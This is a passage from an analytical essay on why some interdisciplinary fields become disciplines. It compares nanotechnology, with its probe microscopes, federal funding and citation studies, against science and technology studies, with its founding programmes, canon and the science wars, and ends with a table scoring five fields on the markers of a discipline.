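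Builders also traded blueprints, software, parts and advice, mostly for free. Those who worked outside a vacuum needed a new standard sample. They settled on graphite partly because Union Carbide would cheaply sell large amounts that were slightly too impure for its own use. By 1989 talks on graphite outnumbered talks on semiconductors at the annual conference. Quate's students learned to make cantilevers in batches using chip-industry methods, and by 1990 he was sending the surplus to friends and collaborators, sometimes so that he and his students could be co-authors of the resulting papers.

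Virgil Elings, a physicist in Hansma's department, thought that many scientists would rather buy a microscope than build one. He and his son made a prototype in their garage and entered it in a junior high school science fair, where it came last because the judges believed that nobody could see atoms. His company, Digital Instruments, began selling the Nanoscope in 1987 and sold more than 300 in about three years, at $25,000 to $35,000 each. Customers could move up the waiting list by promising to name the company's founders or employees as co-authors.

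Buyers of the first Nanoscopes had to work out a good deal for themselves, but later models hid their workings, and companies could teach a technician to use one in a day or two. This helps explain why a shared instrument did less to keep specialists working together in nanotechnology than in cognitive neuroscience. An fMRI scanner was little use without a psychologist and a statistician, but a biologist who bought a microscope from Elings needed a physicist much less.

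An archived web page from the national initiative, *Microscopes and Nanoscale Science*, credits advances in microscopy with making nanoscale science possible. Mody, in *Instrumental Community*, objects that the microscopes mattered only because a network of competing and cooperating researchers improved them, shared them and found uses for them. On his account, neither the shared instrument nor the community around it can be singled out as the cause of the other. That community was not yet nanotechnology, since its members published in many journals and only some of them belonged to a common society, the American Vacuum Society. Once ready-made microscopes went on sale, some of the builders began to lead the community toward nanotechnology, and their annual conferences gradually became general nanotechnology meetings. Mody adds in his dissertation that joining the two cultures proved difficult.

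### One name for many lines of work

The US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. Its budget is the sum of what federal agencies allocate to nanotechnology for their own missions, which range from medical research to weapons. The official definition of the field is based on size rather than on a question or a method. It covers haemoglobin, which is about 6 nanometres across, as well as the working parts of a computer chip and many of the particles in a coating.

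The total therefore depends partly on what agencies decide to count. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) notes that NASA's figures now include work by its science directorate that earlier reports left out. A graph of the initiative's funding, however, omits $2.9 billion of supplemental spending in 2020 by the agency that develops medical countermeasures, which is more than the initiative's estimated budget for 2025.

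With that caution, the official total from 2001 to 2026 is nearly $47 billion, including the amount requested for 2026. Louvel (2015), in *Effects of interdisciplinarity on disciplines*, gives a total of $21 billion as of 2014, so more than half of the money has come since then. The budget divides as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Purpose | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
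| Foundational research | 1,059.6 | 984.7 | 716.5 |
| Applications, devices and systems | 857.3 | 813.5 | 496.3 |
| Research infrastructure and instruments | 250.9 | 250.4 | 211.8 |
| Education and workforce | 26.6 | 24.8 | 9.1 |
| Responsible development | 53.9 | 49.1 | 15.5 |
| Total | 2,248.3 | 2,122.4 | 1,449.1 |

The White House's 2026 request for the National Nanotechnology Initiative was about a third lower than the estimate for 2025. A year earlier, it had asked for a record $2.2 billion, according to the initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2025 Budget*. Much of the change had little to do with nanotechnology. Among the main funders, the National Science Foundation faced the largest proportional cut, from $404 million to $131 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* reports that the administration was trying to cut that agency's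 whole budget by 57%. The Department of War's share was to rise from $361 million to $394 million. A field funded through many agencies is hard to abolish, but its members don't control its budget.

Education and workforce development received just over 1% of the money in 2024. This understates spending on young researchers, because research grants also pay students and postdoctoral fellows, but they usually train in the grant holder's department. The National Science Foundation tried to bring fields together with a programme, begun in 2001, for interdisciplinary teams with at least three principal investigators per project. A physicist, a chemist and a biologist could meet that requirement while each doing their own part of the work. The McDonnell-Pew training grants had made it harder to divide the work this way.

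There was also no obvious common stake like the human genome. The initiative's goals are to keep the United States a leader in nanotechnology, promote commercial products, provide infrastructure, expand the workforce and develop the technology responsibly. An engineer improving a chip and a pharmacologist packaging a cancer drug can both contribute to these goals without needing each other's results.

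### Co-authors and citations

People who study publications have often asked whether scientists from different fields came together in nanotechnology. *Multidisciplinary Cognitive Content Of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (Milojević, 2012) reviews the attempts to answer this question, two of which reached opposite conclusions.

Schummer (2004) compared patterns of co-authorship in more than 600 papers from nanotechnology journals, published in 2002 and 2003, with those in traditional disciplines. He found nothing unusual about the nanotechnology papers. Nanotechnology seemed to consist of several separate fields, each largely confined to one discipline, that had little in common except the prefix "nano".

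Porter and Youtie concluded in 2009, from a study of citations, that nanotechnologists borrow widely. They found about 508,000 nanotechnology papers from 1991 to 2008 in a citation index. The 30,762 papers from the first part of 2008 contained over a million references, which they sorted by the subject of the journal cited. Only 9% of these papers had appeared in biomedical journals, but 64% cited at least one biomedical article. Of the papers in chemistry journals, 91% cited materials science and 77% cited biomedical work.

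They also gave samples of papers a score for how widely their references ranged:

I = 1 − Σ pᵢ pⱼ sᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of a paper's references to field i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of fields i and j, which is 1 for a field compared with itself. The sum runs over every pair of fields, including each field with itself. Suppose half of a paper's references are to chemistry and half to biology, and the two fields have a similarity of 0.2. The sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the paper scores 0.4. If the second field had a similarity to chemistry of 0.8 instead, the paper would score 0.1. The nanotechnology papers from 2008 averaged 0.64.

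The two studies disagree partly because citing someone takes less effort than working with them. A chemist who makes particles for delivering drugs can cite a paper on how cells absorb them but write only with other chemists. The 64% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the average paper had 34 references and needed only one biomedical reference to count. If each reference had an independent 3% chance of being biomedical, 1 − 0.97³⁴, or about 64%, of papers would have at least one. Real references cluster by topic, so the true proportion of biomedical references was probably higher than 3%, but it need not have been large.

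Co-authorship has its own faults as a measure. It shows no collaboration when a scientist trained in both physics and biology writes alone, and it counts some co-authors who did little more than supply a cantilever or move a customer up the waiting list. Schummer's choice of journals also matters, because his sample would have missed chemists and biologists who published in their own fields' journals. Milojević found that nanotechnology journals published only 5.4% of the field's papers between 2000 and 2004, and that the vocabulary of those papers was closest to that of condensed matter and applied physics.

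Both studies found that nanotechnology was not very different from the science around it. Schummer found no more collaboration across disciplines in nanotechnology than elsewhere. Porter and Youtie compared nanotechnology papers in one branch of physics with papers in that branch generally, and the average scores for 2005 were 0.61 and 0.60. Scientists in many fields had begun to cite more widely. An emerging discipline should leave some distinct trace, such as a group of authors who cite and work with one another more than they do their former colleagues, but neither study found such a trace.

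Milojević tried a third approach, based on the words in titles. She assigned 287,106 articles from 1981 to 2004 to 42 parent disciplines according to the journals that published them. Terms such as "carbon nanotube" began in a few disciplines and reached most of the others within about ten years. But when she grouped the disciplines by the vocabulary of their nanotechnology papers, she got nine clusters, and the largest of them corresponded to established fields such as applied physics, materials science and analytical chemistry.

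This is roughly what one would expect of a pidgin. Scientists in many disciplines shared words for the new materials, while each discipline kept its own vocabulary for the questions it asked about them. Titles are a crude guide to language, though, since a physicist and a pharmacologist who both write "nanoparticle" may mean different things.

Titles are no better at separating new work from old work under a new name. In Milojević's data, the number of articles published each year grew more than twentyfold between 1981 and 2004. But she selected articles by the nanotechnology terms in their titles, and an author hoping to benefit from the fashion would add those same terms. The spread of "carbon nanotube" is better evidence of new research because the term refers to a particular material and can't simply be added to an old project, as "nanoscale" can.

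The growth in journals also needs careful interpretation, because the number of journals is better evidence of publishers' hopes than of where scientists sent their best work. Louvel cites a count of over 160 nanotechnology journals founded in the 1990s, and attributes the rise in publications partly to editorial opportunism and branding. Milojević found 7,493 papers in specialised journals over five years, which would be fewer than ten a year for each of 160 journals. Most of the journals must have been very small, absent from the index or founded later.

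In 2005 the Web of Science, then the largest citation index, introduced a category for nanoscience and nanotechnology. The category made the field easier to find and count, but the company that runs the index created it, not a society of nanotechnologists. Finardi and Lamberti (2021), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity in nanoscience and nanotechnology*, examined which other categories its journals also belonged to. The mix changed most in the first years and was more stable in the 2010s, with some fields much better represented than others. This suggests that the category had stopped changing quickly but still overlapped with other fields. It does not show whether the scientists had developed a common approach, because the study measured the labels of journals rather than the content of articles.

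### Taking the money and staying put

Louvel asked scientists what they wanted from the new name, which publication counts cannot show. In 2011 and 2012 she interviewed 62 researchers in nanomedicine, the use of nanotechnology in medicine, 37 in France and 25 at four University of California campuses. They supported funding for interdisciplinary work, but she found no wish among them to make nanomedicine a discipline. They identified with their own specialties and regarded nanotechnology as a set of tools.

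The nano label helped researchers reach funders. A bioengineer in California told Louvel that talking about nanomedicine "has more value for funding agencies" because it shows that physicists and engineers have something to offer medicine. A chemical engineer described presenting the same work as biomedical or as nanotechnology, "depending who we are trying to raise money from". A materials scientist who had once made tiny structures for the microelectronics industry now used similar concepts to make them for medicine.

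Not all of this was relabelling. The materials scientist had applied old methods to new problems, and a chemist who tests particles on living cells has to learn something about cells. The chemical engineer's case is closer to relabelling, since only the description of the work changed. Louvel chose her interviewees from the leaders of publicly funded projects, so she heard mainly from people who had been good at presenting their work this way. Her interviews can show that the practice existed and how it worked, but not how much of the $47 billion went to research that would have happened anyway.

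Chemists, physicists and engineers benefited most. They could publish nanomedicine papers in leading chemistry journals, where some biological data made an article easier to get accepted. They could also get jobs in more than one kind of department. A developmental biologist told Louvel that her university's department of cell and molecular biology had hired people who had not taken a biology class since high school. A bioengineer said his department would never hire someone with only a biology degree.

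Biologists did less well, often supplying data or testing what others had made and seldom leading the projects. The developmental biologist's nanomedicine papers appeared in niche journals rather than her usual ones. Biologists' position in nanomedicine was the reverse of their position in bioinformatics, but in both fields the people who felt undervalued were working on someone else's question. Biologists with that experience had good reason to return to biology, and chemists had no reason to leave chemistry if they could do nanomedicine as chemists.

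Few institutions therefore had "nanomedicine" in their names. Louvel found one nanomedicine department in the United States and three laboratories in France. In nanotechnology more broadly, some universities created dedicated units, such as the nanoscale college in Albany, New York, and the nanoengineering department at the University of California, San Diego. But the national programme did not depend on such units, because chemistry departments could also receive its grants.

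Louvel contrasts nanomedicine with biomedical engineering, which became a discipline in the United States in the 1990s and 2000s when the Whitaker Foundation, a private charity, decided to fund its 80 university departments. A department has to keep hiring, teaching and promoting people in its own name after a grant ends. The comparison suggests that the purpose of the money mattered more than the amount. But the comparison is brief, and the foundation may have chosen a field that was already close to becoming a discipline.

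The initiative also supported a smaller trade, between nanoscientists and social scientists. The National Science Foundation paid for two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, where scholars from fields such as science and technology studies worked with nanoscientists to examine the technology and its likely effects. The social scientists needed access to laboratories, but the nanoscientists could finish their experiments without them, so the exchange relied heavily on the funder. The centres closed when their grants ended. They left trained people and a body of research, but much of the social science on nanotechnology had never required talking to nanoscientists. Milojević cites a review of more than 120 such studies, 90% of which analysed publications and patents. Public money for "responsible development", which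 also covers health and safety research, was $53.9 million in 2024, and the request for 2026 was $15.5 million.

The request cut research infrastructure much less, by about 15% from the 2025 estimate. In 2025 the US National Academies, which review the initiative for the government, recommended that Congress reauthorize it as the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure and focus it on renewing and expanding shared instruments, staff and facilities. They also wanted agencies to consider how broad and varied each facility's users are, a measure on which a facility does better if its users come from many disciplines.

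## Science and technology studies, a field without a common instrument

The centres in Arizona and California where social scientists worked with nanoscientists drew on science and technology studies (STS). Scholars in this field study how scientists come to accept a claim as fact, why engineers settle on one design rather than another, and how science and society change each other. They have no scanner, microscope or sequence collection that all of them need. Yet the field has had a journal since 1971 and a society since the mid-1970s, and some universities have STS departments and doctorates. Either a field can get this far without a shared instrument, or something else served the same purpose in STS.

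### A course for science students

Before the 1960s, historians, philosophers and sociologists of science mostly worked apart. Martin, Nightingale and Yegros-Yegros (2011), in *Science and Technology Studies*, credit Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* with bringing them together. Several of the field's founders, including Kuhn, were former physicists who remembered the Second World War and worried about the links between physics and the military.

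At Edinburgh the field began with an effort to broaden the science degree. A committee of scientists there, including the geneticist C. H. Waddington and the physicist Peter Higgs, was responding to a 1959 lecture in which the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow complained that the sciences and the arts had become two separate cultures. According to EASST Review (2016), the magazine of the field's European society, the committee enlisted David Edge, who had a doctorate in radio astronomy and was making science programmes for the BBC. He proposed a course to remedy science graduates' ignorance of literature, art, religion and philosophy.

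The result was the Science Studies Unit, which the University of Edinburgh's archive record, *Science Studies Unit, 1970-1979*, dates to 1966. ISSTI, the university's research network on science and innovation, gives 1964, but that must be too early, because its own newsletter dates Edge's proposal for a department to May 1965 (ISSTI, 2016). Edge's colleagues included Barry Barnes, who had trained in chemistry, David Bloor, who had trained in mathematics and psychology, and the historian Steven Shapin. Scientists had created the unit's posts to educate science students, and Edge and his colleagues used them to start a research programme on science itself.

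In the United States, three scientists and a philosopher founded Cornell University's Program on Science, Technology and Society in 1969. Sheila Jasanoff, a lawyer with a doctorate in linguistics, joined in 1978. In *The Floating Ampersand* (Jasanoff, 2016), she connects the programme with public worries of the time, such as nuclear weapons, pesticides and the Vietnam War, and recalls that it at first failed to interest social scientists. Cornell's scholars studied what society should do about technologies such as nuclear power, while those in Edinburgh studied how scientists establish facts. The Edinburgh group called its subject science studies because at first it did not study technology. The name "science and technology studies" spread gradually and was common by the early 1990s, so STS can now stand for either that or "science, technology and society".

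| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1966 | Edinburgh opens its Science Studies Unit |
| 1969 | Cornell starts its programme |
| 1971 | The journal now called *Social Studies of Science* begins |
| 1975 | Scholars form the Society for Social Studies of Science (Jasanoff gives 1976) |
| 1976 | A second journal, *Science, Technology & Human Values*, begins |
| 1977 | The first handbook appears |
| 1981 | European scholars form their own association |
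| 1991 | Cornell turns its programme into a department |
| 1995, 2007 | The second and third handbooks appear |

Edge co-founded the 1971 journal, helped found the European association and was prominent in the American-based society. Yet none of his writings is among the 155 works that Martin and colleagues identify as the core of the field.

### What a newcomer could copy

The Edinburgh group gave the field a rule that others could follow. Sociologists had usually explained only scientists' mistakes, as if correct beliefs needed no explanation. In 1976 Bloor argued for explaining successful and failed science with the same kinds of causes, a principle he called symmetry. On this view, the truth of a claim does not explain why anybody came to believe it. A student can apply the rule to any past dispute by setting aside who turned out to be right and asking what persuaded each side at the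 time.

*Laboratory Life*, which Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar published in 1979, offered something closer to a technique. Latour had observed the staff of a hormone laboratory in California for about two years, as an anthropologist might study a village. One of the book's methods is to sort scientists' statements by how firmly they present something as a fact. "This hormone may be a chain of three amino acids" is a guess someone might make in conversation. "Smith's group has reported that the hormone is a chain of three amino acids" is a claim still attributed to particular people. "The hormone is a chain of three amino acids" belongs in a textbook, and eventually people in the laboratory stop saying even that, because everybody knows it. The observer follows one statement through conversations, drafts and papers, and records what made the scientists add or drop a qualification. A new student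 could learn to sort statements in an afternoon, but learning which ones matter takes much longer.

Studies of controversies provided another model. In 1979 Dorothy Nelkin, whom the founders of Cornell's program had hired to study problems they had little time for, edited a collection on American disputes over nuclear waste, car air bags, a dangerous workplace chemical and other subjects. In case after case, people interpreted the same observations differently according to their position in society, and the more powerful side usually got its way. This pattern recurred in disputes that otherwise had little in common, so anyone who had read one of these studies had a model for the next.

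In the interview *ST(&amp;)S*, Pickersgill and Jasanoff (2018) discuss whether the field has methods of its own. Jasanoff names laboratory and controversy studies, done in particular ways. But she writes that the members of Cornell's department were "held together more by the subject matter they studied" than by how they studied it.

A method like symmetry also makes people depend on each other less than an fMRI scanner does. A psychologist who ignores the physicist's part of a brain scan gets no usable result, but a philosopher who rejects symmetry can still write about science. The scientists being studied need the method even less, so the scholar has to offer them something else.

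*Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013) describes the time Shannon Conley, a political scientist, spent in a genetics laboratory in Vancouver. The staff feared that she had come to look for damaging information about them. She won their confidence by learning to run a polymerase chain reaction, which copies a stretch of DNA. The researcher who taught her photographed her result as a model for others. She taught him some sociology in return, and he later asked her to help find speakers for a workshop on genetics and society. Conley co-wrote the article, and her project lasted only three months, but it is telling that the trade began with the geneticists' technique rather than hers.

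### The canon and the citation index

A handbook can give newcomers a common reading list. The 1977 handbook borrowed heavily from other disciplines, but the 2007 editors thought the field was mature enough to export ideas. Martin and colleagues used the handbooks to identify the works that the field's experts considered most important.

They took the three general handbooks and two on the quantitative study of science, from 1988 and 2004. The five contain 136 chapters and 12,354 references to about 9,759 different works, and the chapters cite 94.6% of those works only once or twice. To avoid favouring older works, Martin and colleagues gave each one a score:

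J = 100 × A / E

Here A is the number of chapters that cite the work, and E is the number that could have, because they appeared at least a year after it. A work with a J of at least 3.3, or about one citation for every 30 chapters, counted as core. These are the six highest scorers, with the numbers of chapters worked back from their scores:

| Work | Chapters that could cite it | Chapters that did | J | Citations a year in all fields |
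|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latour, *Science in Action* (1987) | 121 | 29 | 24 | 154 |
| Latour and Woolgar, *Laboratory Life* (1979) | 121 | 23 | 19 | 79 |
| Kuhn, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) | 136 | 23 | 16.9 | 403 |
| Jasanoff, *The Fifth Branch* (1990) | 100 | 15 | 15 | 28 |
| Shapin and Schaffer, *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985) | 121 | 17 | 14 | 45 |
| Price, *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) | 136 | 19 | 14 | 29 |

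Fewer than a quarter of the 121 chapters that could have cited the leading book, Latour's, did so. That share probably understates agreement in the main part of the field, because 55 of the chapters came from the quantitative handbooks. If none of those 55 cited the book, 44% of the others did.

Martin and colleagues infer that STS scholars agree on their core works about as much as researchers in innovation studies do, because the same cut-off produced 155 works in one field and 147 in the other. But the count is a poor measure of agreement, because it would be low both if every author cited the same twenty books and little else (about twenty works) and if no two authors cited the same book (none). The scores of the leading works are better evidence, and they are also nearly equal, at 24.0 and 23.8.

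Seventeen of the top twenty works are books. Martin and colleagues suggest that scholars who do not separate theory from evidence in their case studies find it hard to be brief. A newcomer therefore learns largely from long examples. Treating a few of them as a canon also has a drawback, and Jasanoff (2012) asked what the field gains and loses by choosing two milestone books, one of them Kuhn's, from so many.

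For a time, part of the field shared an instrument, the Science Citation Index. Developed in the 1960s, it records which papers cite which others. Sociologists used it to study how scientists gain recognition. The historian Derek de Solla Price, who co-edited the field's first handbook, used quantitative data to trace the growth of science over three centuries. But many STS scholars fiercely resisted counting citations, partly because nobody had a good theory of what a citation means.

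The people who counted citations gradually left science and technology studies. They started the journal *Scientometrics* in 1978 and their own conference series ten years later. The American-based and European societies had mainstream sessions on citation counting at their joint meeting in 1996, but none at the one in 2000. Amsterdam's department of science dynamics dissolved at the end of 1999 because its specialised groups had little left to discuss with one another.

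Martin and colleagues found the same division when they grouped the core works by features such as who cites them and the words in their titles. The works fell most naturally into two clusters, 127 works of mainstream STS and 28 of quantitative research. Their choice of handbooks ensured that some quantitative works would make the list, but the clusters also differ sharply in who cites them. Management, economics and engineering journals supplied 52% of the citations to the smaller cluster and about 13% of those to the larger one.

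So the index gave its users a reason to stay together but little reason to stay with everyone else. It was never fully a shared instrument, because a scholar following an argument in a laboratory could work without it. By contrast, Martin and colleagues think that statistics on research spending, publications and patents may have helped bind innovation studies together. They also suggest that the fields differed because innovation studies had prominent scholars who built institutions and brought people together. Price did this in the United States for a while, but he died early.

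### Who paid for the posts

Jasanoff's career shows how precarious the early American posts were. Cornell first gave her a half-time fellowship from what remained of the programme's founding grant. Three other researchers there, all funded by grants, had applied to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for money to compare chemical regulation across countries. The agency told them to add legal expertise and include Germany. Jasanoff had a law degree and knew German, so she helped rewrite the proposal. In 1987 Cornell gave her tenure although she belonged to no department.

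The larger change came in 1991, when the NSF gave Cornell about $1 million for graduate training. It was one of only three such grants in the early 1990s, according to Jasanoff's *The Road to STS*. The others went to the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Minnesota. The same year, Cornell made the programme a department with the equivalent of 14 full-time posts. Six were wholly in the new department, and the rest were joint appointments. The faculty came from about eight fields and included a civil engineer, an economist, a biologist, philosophers and historians.

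The grant helped, but Cornell had already begun to discuss a department. It also had an endowed post, and its dean, a physicist, believed in the subject. When Jasanoff later listed American programmes, she included Cornell and San Diego but not Minnesota. She says her list is incomplete, so Minnesota's absence only weakly suggests that a training grant was not enough without a university willing to create posts.

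Sociologists were less helpful than physicists. The chair of Cornell's sociology department joined the first search for a senior STS scholar, in 1989, but the search failed and the department withdrew from the next one. The department initially refused a joint appointment to Trevor Pinch, the British sociologist whom the programme then hired. The sociologists had more reason than the physicists to see the new field as a competitor.

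Some of the first jobs in science and technology studies involved teaching scientists and engineers. This was the purpose of Edinburgh's Unit, and Jasanoff recalls that the NSF official behind the training grants took the Unit as his model. He wanted scientists and engineers to learn to think about the social implications of their work. The teaching was still going on in 2005–06, when a first-year course at the University of Edinburgh used historical case studies, assumed no technical knowledge and had room for 250 students from any discipline.

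It is harder to tell how many later posts depended on such courses. Jasanoff argues that computer science students who would avoid a history of Western civilisation might take an STS course on their own subject, but she gives no enrolment figures. There is even less evidence that teaching medical students created many jobs. Martyn Pickersgill, who interviewed her, holds a post named after the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, in Edinburgh's medical school, but that shows medical support for research in the field rather than demand for teaching.

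Hybrid positions plausibly helped establish the field, because they came before its first journal. Edinburgh employed former scientists to work on the sociology and philosophy of science five years before that journal appeared. A common stake is harder to find. Scientists and social critics at Cornell shared a concern about dangerous technologies, but physicists did not need a sociologist's findings to finish their experiments, and philosophers could study scientific reasoning without watching anyone in a laboratory.

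### The science wars

In the 1990s prominent American physicists and British biologists publicly attacked STS in what became known as the science wars. The most famous episode was a 1996 hoax in which the physicist Alan Sokal published a deliberately absurd article in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, not STS. Critics often treated the two fields as one and called everyone in them a social constructivist, including several STS scholars who opposed social constructivism. Some blamed STS for the US government's failure to fund a giant particle accelerator, but Martin and colleagues doubt that STS had that much political influence.

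The critics had two serious complaints. The first was that people without scientific training could not understand the science they were studying. STS scholars answered that they wanted to study science as they would any other culture, without accepting its view of the world in advance. The second complaint was about symmetry, the rule that true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way. This is a rule of method, but it can sound like a denial that true and false beliefs differ. The philosopher John Dupré argued that some STS scholars had gone that far. He pointed out that if interests and prejudices explain every scientific belief and nature explains none, nobody can criticise a particular belief for resting on prejudice instead of evidence. The objection was awkward for STS, which had grown partly out of political criticism of science.

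Harry Collins's work on expertise gave a good answer to the first complaint. After he had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, one of them asked him and a real physicist written questions, then tried to tell which was which. According to Gorman and colleagues, Collins was taken for the physicist slightly more often than the real one was. The test showed that an outsider can acquire interactional expertise, which the critics had doubted. It did not show that Collins could judge a new experiment, because the questions were brief and the test measured conversation.

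The dispute also weakened scientists' trust in STS. This was a practical problem because scientists had founded the Edinburgh and Cornell programmes and had approved many of the posts. Jasanoff wrote in *Coming of Age in Science and Technology Studies* that the field had to "restore its credibility among scientists" and overcome its own divisions before it could do more in science policy or engineering education.

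The attacks did not unite the field either, as outside pressure sometimes does. Latour and Bloor were arguing in print by 1999, and the citation analysts disappeared from the joint meeting between 1996 and 2000. Their split from the rest of the field had begun in the late 1970s, however, so the science wars cannot have caused it.

The evidence for lasting isolation is weak. Martin and colleagues found that, among single-authored papers citing the core works after 1997, the number of North American users fell by 11% while the number of Europeans rose by 40%. The quarrel might explain the North American decline, but British scientists had joined the attack too. Jasanoff describes the 2000s as a period of global growth, with more countries forming their own STS societies. The science wars probably lost the field some friends among laboratory scientists without stopping its expansion elsewhere.

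### Islands and highways

Jasanoff (2010), in *A Field of Its Own*, argues that STS has its own subject and should not be a mere meeting place for older disciplines. She compares two maps of the disciplines. On the first, they border one another without gaps, like the states of the mainland United States, and an interdisciplinary field is like a highway between them. On the second, they are islands, as in the Indonesian archipelago. Their shapes owe much to chance, and a new field can form in the large unexplored areas between them without taking territory from existing ones. She thinks the second map fits STS better, and that STS needs clearer boundaries and its own standards of quality and progress.

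In Gorman and colleagues' account, by contrast, historians, sociologists, anthropologists and psychologists who wanted to study science found that they needed one another's expertise, and slowly developed a creole. That sounds more like the highway. Cornell's department has many joint appointments, which fits their account better than Jasanoff's. The pattern of citations does too, since historians and philosophers of science were over 40 times as likely as the average scholar to cite the core works, and sociologists nearly 25 times. But Jasanoff can reply that a field's origins don't determine what it later becomes, and that concepts such as symmetry now belong to STS.

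The case against a separate discipline rests on the field's success. Anthropologists, historians and philosophers now study science and technology in their own departments, so a university may see no need for another. Jasanoff replies that those departments rarely hire people whose main interest is knowledge or technology, because they focus on something else, such as culture or social organisation. She cites McGill University's sociology department as an example but gives no general hiring figures. She admits that she may be in a minority even among STS scholars. In *STS as a Lens to Study Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity*, for example, Sørensen (2021) largely shares the anthropologist Sharon Traweek's criticisms of disciplines and the authority they claim.

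Jasanoff founded a programme at Harvard in 2002 and deliberately made it inclusive. Its talks drew large audiences from across the university, but as of 2016 the administration had not approved doctoral training or dedicated posts. Administrators saw little reason to pay for more work on science and society because so many people at Harvard were already doing it.

STS therefore has some markers of a discipline everywhere and others only at some universities. Its journals and societies are secure. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology offers a doctorate that combines STS with history and anthropology, and Cornell and University College London offer bachelor's degrees. The University of Edinburgh tends to keep its dedicated degrees for postgraduates, and the Unit's successor there is still a teaching and research group. STS graduates find jobs in many fields, and some of Cornell's have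 joined leading sociology departments. This is good for the graduates, but it means other disciplines often decide who gets hired. Jasanoff also thinks the field has neglected training. She wants all its scholars to know its history and main debates, which suggests that many do not.

STS scholars have been more successful at supplying ideas to others, including much of the theory that people use to compare new fields. That theory includes Collins's work on expertise and Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer's study of the amateurs and professionals at a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, which ranks eighth among the core works. Management scholars later took up the study's idea of objects that groups can share without agreeing on what they mean. According to Martin and colleagues, they reversed the idea, using it for objects that create shared meaning.

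## Which conditions separate the fields that formed from those that did not

Science and technology studies (STS) developed a journal, a society and doctorates, although it had no instrument that all its scholars needed. Nanotechnology had famous instruments and billions of dollars in funding, yet many of its scientists remained physicists, chemists or engineers. So neither instruments nor money alone can explain why some trading zones become disciplines.

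The table compares the five fields. The first three rows list the proposed conditions, with the date each appeared, and the other five list the markers of a discipline. A condition can only help explain markers that came after it.

| | Bioinformatics | Cognitive science | Cognitive neuroscience | Nanotechnology | STS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared instrument | Yes, 1965 | Partly, by 1977 | Yes, about 1980 | Yes, 1981 | No |
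| Hybrid positions | Yes, 1989 | Rare, before 1974 | Yes, 1985 | Rare, 1980s | Yes, 1966 |
| Common stake | Yes, from 1990 | Partly, 1978 | Yes, 1988 | No | No |
| Own journal and society | Yes, 1985 and 1997 | Yes, 1977 and 1979 | Yes, 1989 and 1994 | Partly, 1990s | Yes, 1971 and 1975 |
| Own degrees | Yes, 1989 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Own posts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
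| Agreed core training | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Own standards of judgement | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

Many of these entries are judgment calls. Computer simulation counts as only a partly shared instrument for cognitive science because philosophers and anthropologists could work without it. The Science Citation Index does not count as a shared instrument for STS because only the quantitative scholars needed it. The genome project is dated from its start in 1990, although many biologists opposed it then. Cognitive scientists stated a common aim in 1978, but most AI researchers could build working programs without pursuing it. At Cornell, scientists and social critics both worried about dangerous technologies, but neither group needed the other's results.

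Hybrid positions are harder to date. They could be dated from 1965, when Margaret Dayhoff's group was already combining chemistry and computing. The table uses 1989, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired Lawrence Hunter, because such posts were very rare before then. They remained scarce for years afterward. In 1991 the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) began a career award to bring mathematicians, computer scientists, physicists and others into genome research, but it made only three or four awards a year. When a staff member telephoned about 15 scientists in the field for NHGRI's late-1990s review, *Computational and Mathematical Biology Applications to Genomics and Genetics Research*, most had never heard of the award. In cognitive science a few people held joint appointments, and some biologists spent time in the microscope builders' laboratories, but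 neither arrangement was common or lasting enough to count as a "yes" in the table.

Nanotechnology gets only "partly" on the journals marker because its journals publish a small fraction of its research. Cognitive neuroscience gets "partly" for degrees because its federal training programmes prepare students for degrees in other fields. Its summer institute and reference book provide some common training. Handbooks do the same for STS, though Sheila Jasanoff thinks many STS scholars do not know their field's main debates. All five fields get "partly" for posts, but they differ greatly. A fifth of the bioinformaticians in the British survey worked in places that focused mainly on bioinformatics, whereas cognitive science had only four departments that granted doctorates.

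Standards of judgement were the hardest to assess. Cognitive neuroscience gets a "yes" because by 2004 its referees were rejecting work on social behaviour using standards of their own. Bioinformaticians referee one another's papers, but biologists have often decided their grants and promotions. Many of the scientists NHGRI interviewed thought the NIH's review panels could not always judge interdisciplinary proposals. Some reviewers in cognitive science seem to apply psychology's rule that a paper needs an experiment. STS has principles of its own, such as symmetry, but Jasanoff was still calling for clearer standards in 2010.

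If a field gets one point for each marker it has and half a point for a partial one, bioinformatics scores 4 out of 5, cognitive neuroscience and STS 3.5, cognitive science 3 and nanotechnology 1.5. Only the top and bottom positions are secure. Cognitive science would tie with the two fields above it if cognitive scientists agreed on even part of what to teach. It still seems right to count those two as fields that formed and cognitive science as one that did not, because a field without a common core has no language in which to train newcomers from the start. This choice affects all the tests that follow.

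### Instruments that need more than one specialist

Having a shared instrument does not separate the fields that formed from those that did not. Nanotechnology had one and STS did not. In bioinformatics, the sequence collection predated the first journal by 20 years and the society by 32. But the instruments differed in how much their users depended on one another. Brain imaging always needed several kinds of specialist, whereas biologists could soon use a probe microscope without a physicist.

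Many disciplines adapt devices such as the laser, the oscilloscope and computer simulation to their own purposes. Marcovich and Shinn argue in *Regimes of science production and diffusion* that such a device gives its users some common language, but that each discipline also strengthens its own identity by adapting it. If they are right, disciplines should stay separate even when many of them share an instrument.

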